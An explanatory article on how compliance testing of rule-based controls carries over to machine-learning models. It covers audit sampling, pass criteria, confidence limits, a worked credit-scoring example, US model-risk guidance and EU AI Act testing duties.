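# Compliance testing of machine-learning models: threshold, fairness, adversarial and stability tests compared with tests of rule-based controls

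## How rule-based controls are tested, and which assumptions a model breaks

Compliance testing checks whether an organisation's procedures do what a law, a policy or an accounting framework requires. Auditors and compliance staff do most of it, and they mainly test controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or detect errors or breaches of a rule. A control may be a second signature on a large payment, a monthly comparison of two ledgers, or code that blocks an invoice with no purchase order. Coded controls are usually rule-based, meaning that their output follows from fixed written logic, so a tester can work out the right answer for any case in advance.

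Organisations also make decisions with models, which are statistical or machine-learning systems that developers fit to data. Lenders use them to score applicants, and other firms use them to flag suspicious payments or sort job applications. A model can replace a rule at the same point in a process, but only some of the tests designed for rules also work for models. The others depend on assumptions that hold for rules and fail for models, so a tester who reuses them unchanged may get a pass that is only weak evidence of compliance.

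*AS 2201*, a standard on auditing internal control over financial reporting, is the main account of how rule-based controls are tested at US listed companies. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. Financial reporting is a narrower field than compliance, but the standard's distinctions apply to most controls.

### Design and operation

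Auditors test a control's design and its operation separately. A control is well designed if it would meet its objective when competent people with the right authority ran it exactly as prescribed, and it operates effectively if they do run it that way. Suppose any payment above 10,000 needs a second signature. If staff can split a payment of 12,000 into two of 6,000, the design is deficient, even if every payment above 10,000 is signed twice. If the rule is sound but large payments went out in March without a second signature because the second signatory was away, the operation is deficient.

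The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce. Inquiry, which means asking the people who run a control how it works, produces the least and is not enough on its own to conclude that the control works. Observation, which means watching them run it, produces more, and inspection of the documents the control leaves behind, such as signed vouchers, produces more still. Re-performance produces the most. The auditor carries out the control independently and compares the results, for example by reconciling the March ledgers again from the raw records and checking whether the same differences appear.

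The order reflects how much an auditor must take on trust in each test. Answers to an auditor's questions may be mistaken or self-serving, people are more careful when an auditor is in the room, and a signature proves only that somebody signed. Re-performance requires very little trust, but the auditor must be able to reach the right answer without using the control, a precondition that auditors of rule-based controls seldom need to think about.

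Two further points in the standard matter when a model is involved. First, auditors must test a control directly. They may not infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts, since there may have been no errors for it to catch. Second, a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to evaluate a control's design. The auditor follows a transaction from its origin to the financial records, asking questions and looking at documents, but does not measure anything.

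### Sampling a control that should never fail

A control that people operate hundreds of times a year will sometimes lapse. A deviation is a tested case in which a control did not operate as prescribed. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control can deviate occasionally, because internal control gives reasonable rather than absolute assurance. The auditor must therefore choose a limit, generally called a tolerance, before looking at the results. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, has the auditor set a "tolerable rate" of deviations and suggests 5% or less where the audit relies heavily on the sample and 10% or more where other evidence supports it.

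How many items must the auditor then examine? The simplest plan suits a control that the auditor expects never to fail, and it passes the control only if every sampled item is clean. Suppose the true deviation rate were exactly equal to the tolerance. Each randomly drawn item would then be clean with probability (1 − tolerance), and a sample of n items would be entirely clean with probability (1 − tolerance)^n. The auditor wants that kind of lucky escape to be rare, no more likely than (1 − confidence):

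(1 − tolerance)^n ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − tolerance), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest adequate sample:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerance), rounded up

At 95% confidence and a 5% tolerance, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean items. The PCAOB sampling standard gives a similar example, in which no deviations in a sample of 60 can support a tolerance of 5%, while two or more can show that the risk of a higher true rate is unacceptable. The example does not cover a single deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain one deviation or none about 19% of the time, so a sample with one deviation falls well short of 95% confidence.

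Published tables do not always match the formula. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), an appendix to the audit guide of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development's inspector general, lists minimum sample sizes for populations of more than 200 items, again with no exceptions expected.

| Confidence | Tolerance | Formula | HUD software figure | HUD published minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 64 | 65 |
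| 95% | 10% | 29 | 32 | 35 |
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 48 | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 23 | 25 |

Rounding accounts for only part of the gap, because the software's figures already exceed the formula's in every row. The appendix does not name the method the software uses. The difference is cautious and does little harm, since 65 clean items against a 5% tolerance give about 96.4% confidence instead of 95%. The auditor's response to a failure matters more. Under the HUD OIG guide, a single exception indicates noncompliance, and the auditor must investigate its nature and cause and judge whether it is material.

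The formula also assumes that the auditor can tell, for each of the 59 items, whether the control did what it should have done. If a clerk approved a payment without the required invoice, for example, the file shows it. A larger sample does not help an auditor who cannot recognise a deviation, so the PCAOB treats that risk separately from sampling risk.

### Automated rules and benchmarking

A sample of fifty-nine items makes sense for a clerk, whose care may vary from day to day, but an automated control needs fewer tests. According to the PCAOB's *AU Section 319*, which newer standards have replaced, the "inherent consistency of IT processing" means that an automated control should keep functioning in the same way unless someone changes the program or the tables and files it uses. Code that applies the right tax rate to one domestic invoice will apply it to the next ten thousand. An auditor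 can therefore test one example of each kind of case that the logic distinguishes, and spend the remaining effort on whether anyone could have altered the program. General IT controls address that risk by governing who may change software, who has access to it and how it runs. AS 2201 likewise treats an automated control as generally lower in risk, provided that the relevant general controls are effective.

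The PCAOB extends this reasoning with a strategy it calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating those tests if two conditions are met. The general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must still test them each time. The auditor must also verify that the control has not changed since the baseline, for instance from a reliable report of when the production programs were compiled. The strategy suits a control that corresponds to one identifiable program in a stable application, and works especially well for purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify the source code.

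The standard's warnings about benchmarking are its most useful part for anyone who tests models. An automated calculation of interest income may depend on a rate table, so editing the table changes the result even if the program stays the same. A control may also depend on an assumption about the data it receives. The standard's example is a control designed for a file of positive amounts, which stops being effective once credits, which are negative, begin to appear in the file. The control fails because the business has changed, even though the program and its tables are the same. For such reasons, the auditor must re-establish the baseline after a period that the PCAOB leaves to depend on the circumstances.

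Other standard-setters are stricter about the interval. AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), an Australian standard that conforms to the international standard ISA 330, lets auditors rely on earlier tests of an unchanged control but requires them to retest it at least every third audit. If the control addresses a significant risk, they must test it in the current period. When circumstances have changed, they must also consider whether an unchanged control is itself a risk. The international rule may change, since the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, IAASB (2026), put proposed revisions to ISA 330 out for consultation in August 2026.

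### A rule and a model side by side

Suppose a lender screens applicants with a rule that declines anyone whose debt exceeds 43% of income. The rule declines an applicant who earns 50,000 and owes 22,000 (44%), but passes one with the same income who owes 21,000 (42%) or 21,500 (exactly 43%, which does not exceed the limit). A tester can verify the rule's logic with a few cases like these, at and around the limit, a technique known as boundary value analysis. The tester must then confirm that the production system runs the tested code, that nobody has altered the 43% limit, and that the income and debt figures match the documents.

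The lender then replaces the rule with a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US banking agencies in April 2026, excludes deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model, so the definition covers the new system but not the old rule. The new system takes an applicant's details and returns a number called a score, which here is the estimated probability of default. The lender declines anyone who scores 0.10 or above, which makes 0.10 the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. A good loan earns the lender 400 and a default loses it 3,600.

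The lender tests the model on 1,500 applicants in two groups, A and B. The example assumes that every applicant's outcome is known, including whether the declined applicants would have repaid a loan. A "positive" is a prediction of default, so a false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but is declined, and a false negative is an applicant who is approved and defaults.

| Invented test set | Applicants | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted (false negatives) | Declined, would have defaulted | Declined, would have repaid (false positives) |
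|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 670 | 30 | 70 | 230 |
| Group B | 500 | 247 | 23 | 54 | 176 |
| Both | 1,500 | 917 | 53 | 124 | 406 |

Suppose the tester re-runs the approved version of the model on all 1,500 applications, gets the same scores, and finds that the lender applied the threshold correctly every time. By the older method, the control operated without deviation, even though it was wrong about 459 applicants (30.6%).

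Both counts are correct, but the first concerns the control's operation and the second mostly concerns its design, because it bears on whether the control meets its objective when it runs exactly as prescribed. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, draws a similar distinction in software engineering terms. Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification. Validation checks that the system meets its user's needs, including whether a medical model reaches the accuracy a clinician requires. This is awkward for auditors, who are used to settling design questions with a walkthrough. A walkthrough of the lender's model would show how data flow in and scores flow out, but it could not reveal the 459.

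### The assumptions that fail

The clean result on operation was possible because re-performing a model only means recomputing its scores. Rule-based testing assumes that the tester can independently find the right answer for every case, for example by working out whether 22,000 is more than 43% of 50,000. A tester cannot work out from an application form whether the applicant will default. A real lender would learn this only later, and only for the applicants it approved, since those it declined never received a loan to repay. For a model, therefore, re-performance, the strongest kind of evidence in the auditor's ranking, shows only that the right software is running.

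Rule-based testing also treats any wrong answer as a defect with a cause that somebody can find and fix. If the old rule had approved an applicant at 44%, something would have been broken. This assumption fails for a model. Suppose the model gives 100 applicants a score of 0.12. If the score is accurate, 12 of them would default and 88 would repay. Lending to all of them would earn 88 × 400 = 35,200 and lose 12 × 3,600 = 43,200, a net loss of 8,000. The lender is therefore right to decline the whole group, even though this produces 88 false positives, none of which indicates a fault in the code or the data. A tester who applied the HUD guide's single-exception standard to outcomes would fail every predictive model and could not tell which were worse. The tester has to measure the rate of each kind of error and compare it with a tolerance.

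Testing a rule also assumes, less obviously, that one tested case represents others like it. This is true of the debt rule, because applicants at 44% and at 60% go down the same branch of the code, and a tester can read the code to confirm it. A fitted model has no such written branches for the tester to rely on. It may combine dozens of inputs and give quite different scores to applicants who look alike to a loan officer. Its errors can also cluster in a kind of case that the test left out. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a legal team uses a system to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. (COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of five US-based accounting and audit associations that publishes a widely used framework for internal control.) The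 system's accuracy is high on clean PDF files but drops sharply on scanned faxes, and no number of successful tests on clean files would have revealed the drop. Testers therefore need samples that represent the cases a model will meet, and they report the result as a rate for that population.

Finally, benchmarking assumes that unchanged code means unchanged behaviour. Adel and colleagues give two reasons why testing machine learning differs from testing ordinary software. Models are driven by data, so the data need testing as well as the program. Models can also adapt to new data, so the same input may later produce a different response. If the lender refits its model on last year's loans, the scores can change even though the code does not. This is the rate-table problem on a large scale, because a model uses fitted numbers in place of a rule's written logic.

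Freezing a scoring model does not remove the difficulty. The model will keep giving the same score to the same application, but the people who apply may change, or a recession may make the same kind of applicant riskier. In another of the COSO cases, an accounting system estimates monthly expenses from past invoices. A supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the system fails to register the change, and the month's expense goes unrecorded until staff review the variances at month end. Like the PCAOB's example of negative amounts, this case shows that data can cause an unchanged program to fail. Auditors have known this for years and could treat it as an exception to look out for when testing rules. It is a normal hazard with models, and the lender cannot use a log of program changes to decide when to retest.

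### What conventional testing still covers

The older methods still work for many of the controls around a model, because a tester can look up the right answers. The tester can check who is able to alter the 0.10 threshold and whether the proper person approved the last change, whether the version in production is the one the validators examined, and whether the incomes on file agree with the payslips. If loan officers may override the model with a manager's approval, the tester can draw 59 overrides at random and check that each was approved. A failure in one of these controls can do as much damage as a poor model, and it is much easier to find. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, COSO likewise recommends that organisations put models and their settings under access control, change management and the other routine IT controls, as they would any other IT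 asset.

A rule that passes its tests can still make bad decisions. The 43% limit, like the model, turns away people who would have repaid and accepts people who will default. Nobody counted these errors, because testers checked only the ratio, which the rule always got right. A tester could run the old rule over the same 1,500 applicants and compare its false positives and false negatives with the model's, and the rule might well do worse. Some of the weakness that seems new in models was already present in rules, but the usual tests weren't designed to measure it. Rules do differ from models in that a tester can check each case against what the rule prescribes, but that is no reason to think rules make better decisions.

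The COSO guidance is among the first attempts by a major control body to say what auditors should do with uncertain outputs. COSO released it on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The guidance describes generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic" and able to be confidently wrong, so controls should treat each output as a claim that needs validation. How much validation is needed depends partly on whether the company relies on the system. If a manager approves journal entries based only on the system's matching of them to supporting documents, the company is relying on the system and should keep evidence to the standard that financial reporting requires, including the model version and the reasons for the choice of sample. If a person rechecks the matching for all or a sample of the entries before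 approval, the company is not relying on the system in this sense, and the evidence can be lighter.

A person can check document matching by finding the right match, but the hypothetical lender's staff cannot re-perform a prediction. For forecasts, COSO recommends a later comparison with actual results, which is slower and assesses the forecasts as a group.

COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to evolve, and that organisations will increasingly replace a single pass-or-fail indicator with a set of tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leakage, how fast the model changes and similar measures. It presents the idea of multiple tolerances as a look ahead, and holds that the foundations of its 2013 framework remain valid. Deloitte goes further and sees a fundamental shift in mindset for management and auditors, from rule-based technology to models with variable outcomes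 and from assurance at a point in time to continuous monitoring.

The COSO guidance addresses generative AI, though COSO notes that the principles frequently apply to other kinds. Unlike a chatbot, a credit-scoring model normally returns the same score each time it receives the same application, and the uncertainty is about whether the applicant will repay. The idea of a tolerance still applies to the lender, but the guidance sets no acceptable error rate for any use and gives no method for deciding how many cases a tester must examine when some errors are certain to appear.

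## Setting pass criteria and sample sizes before testing a model

An auditor testing a rule can take the pass criterion from the rule, but duties that apply to a model's decisions seldom supply one. A policy such as "lend only to people who are likely to repay" contains no number, so somebody must decide what error rate is acceptable and how many cases the tester must examine.

### From a duty to a testable statement

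In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson call turning a requirement into explicit tests "requirement encoding". This takes knowledge of the field where the model will operate, because much of a requirement's meaning is implicit. It also takes knowledge of the technology, so that the tests cover typical weaknesses such as overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does worse on new cases.

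The finished pass criterion needs a metric, a population, a tolerance, a confidence level and a consequence for failing. The hypothetical lender might write its policy as follows.

| Part of the statement | The invented lender's choice |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of approved applicants who default within 12 months |
| Population | Online applicants for personal loans whom the model approves |
| Tolerance | 7% |
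| Confidence level | 95% |
| Consequence of failing | An underwriter reviews every application that scores between 0.07 and 0.10 until a repaired version passes |

The metric has to specify what the errors are a share of. In the invented test set, 53 approved applicants defaulted. They make up 5.5% of the 970 approved applicants, 29.9% of the 177 defaulters and 3.5% of all 1,500 applicants. The lender's policy is about the loans it makes, so it needs the share of approved applicants who defaulted. A bank with a duty to detect suspicious payments would instead need the share of those payments that its model misses.

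A metric also only approximates the duty. Some borrowers repay on time by falling behind on their rent, and the lender's metric counts them as successes. If the policy exists to protect borrowers, the lender needs another measure for that harm, or at least a written note that the test doesn't cover it.

The test population should match the cases the model will handle in use. A pass on online applicants is weak evidence about applicants who come through brokers. The test conditions should also match those the model will face. Ashmore and colleagues point out that, for a driverless car, robustness to changes in the weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast.

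The lender can work out its tolerance from what errors cost. If a share p of approved applicants default, the average profit per loan is

400 × (1 − p) − 3,600 × p = 400 − 4,000p

The profit disappears at a default rate of 10%. If the lender needs 120 per loan to pay for staff and funding, it can accept a rate of up to 7%. This calculation includes only the lender's money, and a regulator who also counted the harm to borrowers might choose a lower figure. Either approach is better than using the 5% that the PCAOB suggests for audit samples, which concerns how often staff fail to carry out a control and is unrelated to the cost of a bad loan.

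The right response to a failed test depends on the cause. Developers can repair an error they can trace, such as the software reading a missing income as zero. If the errors cluster in one kind of case, the organisation can stop using the model for those cases. Human review helps when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as from a phone call with the applicant's employer. Otherwise it may add delay without improving accuracy. If none of these measures brings the risk within the tolerance, the remaining choice is not to use the model. Writing down the consequences of failure before testing matters because, by the time a test fails, the organisation has usually paid for the model and announced a launch date.

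### Why the criteria come first

People who have seen the results can usually find some version of the criteria that the model meets. If the lender's policy had said only that "errors" must stay below 5%, the model would have passed with its 53 defaults counted as a share of all applicants (3.5%) and failed with them counted as a share of approved applicants (5.5%). A manager could honestly choose the lower figure, because good reasons for either choice are easy to think of afterwards.

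Setting the pass criteria and sample size before testing also limits the chance that a model passes by luck. At 95% confidence, a model whose true error rate equals the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing, but only if it gets one attempt. If the developers can draw a fresh sample after each failure, three attempts raise the chance to as much as 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Extending a sample gradually until the result passes also raises this chance. A plan may allow a second look at the data, but only if it includes that look from the start and uses a stricter limit at each look.

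The written plan should also cover small decisions, such as which applications the tester will exclude, how to count a renegotiated loan, and who settles a disputed outcome. Each choice may move the result by only a fraction of a percentage point, but that is often enough to change whether the model passes.

The lender can still change the tolerance if it finds that 7% was a poor choice, perhaps because its funding costs have risen. It can record the result under the old tolerance, explain the change and apply the new figure to new data, so that a later reader can see what happened.

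### Sample sizes when some errors are certain

For a rule-based control, a sample of 59 items with no errors gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below a tolerance of 5%. This plan works badly for a model. A model with a true error rate of 3% is within the tolerance, but it would get all 59 cases right only 17% of the time (0.97^59). The tester needs a plan that allows some errors.

Such a plan relies on the upper confidence limit, the highest true error rate still compatible with the sample at the stated confidence. For k errors in n randomly chosen cases, it is the value of p that solves

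Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 1 − confidence

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is p. With no errors the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, and the equation becomes the one that produced the 59. The model passes if the upper limit is no higher than the tolerance.

Suppose a tester finds 9 errors in 300 cases, a rate of 3%. If the true rate were 5%, the tester would expect 15 errors but would see 9 or fewer about 6.5% of the time. That is more than the 5% chance the plan allows, so the model fails. With 12 errors in 400 cases, the observed rate is again 3%, but a model with a true rate of 5% would make 12 or fewer errors only 3.6% of the time, so the tested model passes.

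McGraw Hill reprints tables of upper limits from the audit sampling guide of the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The limit for 9 errors in 300 is 5.2%. The tables stop at 10 errors, but the formula gives 4.8% for 12 in 400, or 4.9% if rounded up, as the tables' figures appear to be. The table below uses a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence throughout. Its first three upper limits come from the AICPA tables, and the other figures come from the formula.

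| Cases tested | Upper limit if 3% are errors | Most errors that still pass | Chance that a model with a true rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 1 | 19% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 4 | 28% |
| 300 | 5.2% | 8 | 45% |
| 400 | 4.9% | 12 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 38 | 94% |

The last column is easy to overlook. If a tester picks 400 cases because a model with 12 errors would just pass, an acceptable model will fail the test about two times in five. Giving that model a nine-in-ten chance of passing takes somewhat more than 800 cases. With small samples, bad models seldom pass, but many good ones fail, and repeated unfair failures put pressure on the tester to relax the criteria.

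The confidence level can also determine whether a model passes. At 90% confidence, the AICPA tables give an upper limit of 4.7% for the same 9 errors in 300, which would pass. A tester who chose the confidence level after counting the errors could produce either result.

For the invented lender, 53 defaults among 970 approved applicants give an upper limit of about 6.8%, so the model passes at a tolerance of 7%. If the sample had been 300 approved applicants with nearly the same default rate (16 defaults, or 5.3%), the upper limit would have been 8.0% and the model would have failed.

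These calculations assume that the cases are a random sample from the population and that the errors are independent. Loan defaults are often not independent, because a factory closure or a recession affects many borrowers at once. The outcomes of 970 loans made in one good year are therefore weaker evidence about the following year than the formula implies. The result also describes the population as a whole, and comparing groups within it takes larger samples.

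### Finding the right answers

To check a prediction, the tester has to wait for the outcome or find cases where it has already arrived.

Test cases usually come from past cases that the developers did not use to build the model. A model can do well on its training data partly by memorising them, so developers set some cases aside for testing. Guidance from the Federal Reserve mentions both out-of-sample tests, which use these held-out cases, and out-of-time tests, which use cases from a later period. Out-of-time tests are harder and closer to actual use. If the lender holds back a random fifth of its loans from 2022 and 2023 and fits its model on the rest, both groups went through the same economy, while loans from 2024 went through a different one.

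Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse. If developers test the model, adjust it and retest it on the same cases ten times, they will tend to keep the adjustments that happened to suit those cases, and the final score will overstate how well the model performs on new ones. A separate team should keep the final test set and use it once, or as few times as the plan allows.

Outcomes arrive late as well. If the lender counts defaults over 12 months and runs its test in December 2026, the newest usable loans date from December 2025. Including newer loans and counting them as repaid would make the default rate look too low. The lender could get results much sooner by using an early sign instead, such as two missed payments in the first three months. But that is a different metric, because some borrowers who miss early payments recover, and others default in the tenth month without early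 warning.

The recorded outcome may itself be wrong. A bank's processing error can turn a good borrower into a recorded defaulter, and a renegotiated loan may appear in the file as repaid. If a share w of the outcomes is wrong, independently of the model's own error rate e, then the error rate that the tester observes for a yes-or-no prediction is

e × (1 − w) + (1 − e) × w

If the model's true error rate is 3% and 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, the tester would see an error rate of about 4.9%. In a sample of 400 that is 19 or 20 errors, and the model would fail because of the wrong records. But if the training data contain the same mistakes, the model may learn to repeat them, and the tester will count those wrong answers as right.

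One remedy is to have two people determine each outcome separately and a third settle any disagreement. This costs more, and it doesn't help when all three share a misconception. The tester must also check a random sample of all the cases, not only the apparent errors. Rechecking only the apparent errors can remove some from the model's count but can't reveal new ones, so it can only improve the model's result.

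### Applicants the lender declined

A real lender would know the outcomes of the 970 applicants it approved but not of the 530 it declined. It could still calculate the metric in its policy, the default rate among approved applicants (5.5%), but not how many good applicants it declined or what share of defaulters the model identified.

The second of those figures could be anywhere from 0% to 91%, depending on the missing outcomes. The model caught no defaulters if all 530 declined applicants would have repaid, and 530 out of 583 if all of them would have defaulted. The correct figure in the invented data is 124 out of 177, or 70%, but the lender couldn't narrow the range from its own records without further assumptions.

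The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would decline and record how many default. In the example, 23.4% of the 530 declined applicants would default, so lending to 100 of them would lose about 53,600 on average. Even then, 23 defaults in 100 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between roughly 15% and 33%. The lender could save money by sampling only applicants just above the threshold, but it would learn nothing about those with higher scores. The experiment is also ethically questionable because it will leave some people with debts they can't repay, which the policy exists partly to prevent.

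Lenders can instead estimate the missing outcomes from those of approved applicants with similar details, using methods known as reject inference. These methods cost little, but their assumptions are hard to check. The lender has few approved applicants with scores above 0.10, and those few got their loans because a loan officer overrode the model, perhaps after learning something reassuring that isn't in the data. Declined applicants with the same recorded details may be riskier. If the lender fills in the missing outcomes using the model's own scores, it is testing the model against its own predictions.

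Other data can help a little. Some declined applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. But another lender chose them, probably because they looked safer than the other declined applicants, and the loan may have had a different size or interest rate. The lender also has repayment records for some people whom its old debt-to-income rule approved but the model would now decline. Those loans are older, though, and they exclude everyone the old rule declined.

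If none of these is practical, the lender can limit its claim to approved applicants and state that it does not know how many good applicants it declines. That is honest, but a test programme that uses only convenient data will still protect the lender better than the people it turns away, because the lender can easily count the errors that cost it money but has no record of those that harm applicants.

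### What US bank supervisors ask for

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance divides validation into three components. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For the invented lender, a reviewer might ask why the developers chose a 12-month period and whether the training data include a recession. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, such as the 53 defaults. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

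The agencies set no error rate, confidence level or sample size. They refer to performance thresholds that the bank has set, and say that material errors or persistent deviations outside those thresholds may call for adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but sound practice then includes measures such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Internal auditors evaluate whether the validation is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, and generally do not repeat the validators' work.

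SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. It states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although a footnote leaves open possible action over violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this slightly, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A US bank that writes no pass criteria therefore breaks no rule in this guidance, but it may struggle to defend itself if a model causes serious losses.

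The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance does cover conventional credit-scoring models. But *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance specific to credit scoring. According to the bulletin, the agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about the use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

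### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its main testing duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, broadly those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A threshold here is a pass limit, closer to the lender's 7% tolerance than to the score of 0.10 at which the lender's decision changes.

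Unlike the US guidance, that wording makes advance commitment a legal duty. But Article 9 gives no figures and does not specify whether a "probabilistic" threshold limits the error rate in the sample or the upper confidence limit. For example, 9 errors in 300 would meet a 5% limit on the sample error rate but not on the upper confidence limit. Providers who want a test that holds up to scrutiny should use the upper confidence limit, because a limit on the sample rate would let them pass a poor model by testing very few cases.

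Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges or by what standard. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. For the lender, this would mean trying to improve the model before relying on underwriters to catch its mistakes.

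*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article again sets no number, but a lender that buys its model from a vendor can check whether the model achieves the declared accuracy on the lender's own applicants.

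None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review includes credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

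The amending regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. These standards could eventually supply some of the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has reviewed a standard and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

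The standards work finished so far concerns management more than measurement. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for developing standards to support the Act, announced the first one. The standard sets out a quality management system, including governance and documentation, and relates mainly to Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, still listed the European standards on risk management, bias, datasets and cybersecurity as under development, along with an international standard on measuring the performance of classification models. The logging standard may not appear until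 30 May 2027, the publication date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

The process has drawn criticism too. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request of 27 November for more openness about how the standards bodies work. If a future standard set numerical limits, its drafters would be deciding how much error the public must accept, so it is important to know who they are.

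### Fixed limits or expert judgement

Both regimes let the organisation that builds or uses the model set the numbers. Some critics would prefer regulators to set them. A common limit would let outsiders compare models and stop a provider from choosing a tolerance that its model already meets. It would also protect testers, who could point to the limit when a manager wanted a different answer.

No single limit suits every use. The lender's model is wrong about 30.6% of applicants and still earns 176,000 on the invented test set, because most of its errors are cautious ones. The same error rate would be far too high in a system that reads incomes from payslips. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies say that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with a different risk profile, and this applies strongly to tolerances. An error rate also gives every mistake the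 same weight. Assigning costs to errors, as the lender did, helps when the harm is financial, but is much less convincing when the harm is unlawful discrimination.

Organisations can also meet a limit in ways that defeat its purpose. The lender could bring its default rate well below 7% by declining far more people, but that rate doesn't count the declined applicants who would have repaid. A second limit on wrongly declined applicants would solve this in principle, but the lender can't observe whether the people it declined would have repaid. Someone with experience has to judge whether the number of refusals looks reasonable.

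Expert judgement has a weakness too, because experts can give in to pressure. An expert who learns a week before launch that a model has scored 5.2% against a limit of 5.0% will be tempted to call the difference immaterial. The difference is small, but every limit produces near misses, and an organisation that forgives them has in practice adopted a looser, unwritten limit. A better response to a near miss is to test more cases under a plan that allowed for further testing in advance.

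Expert judgement and numerical criteria conflict less if they apply at different times. Experts should choose the metric and the tolerance before the test, when they don't know which choice favours the model, and the result should then determine whether the model passes. The agencies' guidance supports part of this arrangement. It calls for critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes, and it recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, partly to check the expert judgement that went into the model.

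Experts should still be free to reject a model that meets its limits. If a validator found that most of the lender's 53 defaults came from one town where a factory had closed, they could reasonably hold the model back even though 6.8% is within the tolerance. But a sales manager should not be free to approve a model that is outside the tolerance because they consider 7.2% close enough.

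## Testing the decision threshold

The lender's 7% tolerance limits defaults across all its approved loans, while the threshold of 0.10 determines whether each applicant is approved. A small mistake in the threshold can therefore change many decisions while the lender still passes the test in its written policy.

The standard way to test a rule's limit is boundary value analysis. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, trace it to the observation that software often fails at the edges between "equivalence partitions", ranges of input that the software should treat alike. The lender's old debt rule had two partitions, ratios up to and including 43% and ratios above 43%. A tester would try 42.99%, 43% and 43.01%, and expect the first two to pass and the third to be declined. If the software declines the applicant at 43%, the programmer has probably written "at or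 above" instead of "above". If it passes the applicant at 43.01%, it may be rounding to the nearest whole percent. An applicant at 60% would get the right answer despite either fault, so a tester who picks values at random can easily miss both.

The method needs few tests when a program has few inputs. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that adds two whole numbers. The tester tries five values for each input (the lowest and highest permitted values, the value next to each, and one value in between), which makes 25 combinations.

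Testers can also use boundary values to check whether the lender's software compares a score with 0.10 correctly. But the 43% limit was the policy itself, whereas the 0.10 threshold depends on a financial calculation and on the accuracy of the scores, either of which may be wrong. Because the scores depend on many inputs at once, a tester who knows that the decision changes at 0.10 still doesn't know which kinds of applicant fall on each side, or whether the differences between them make sense.

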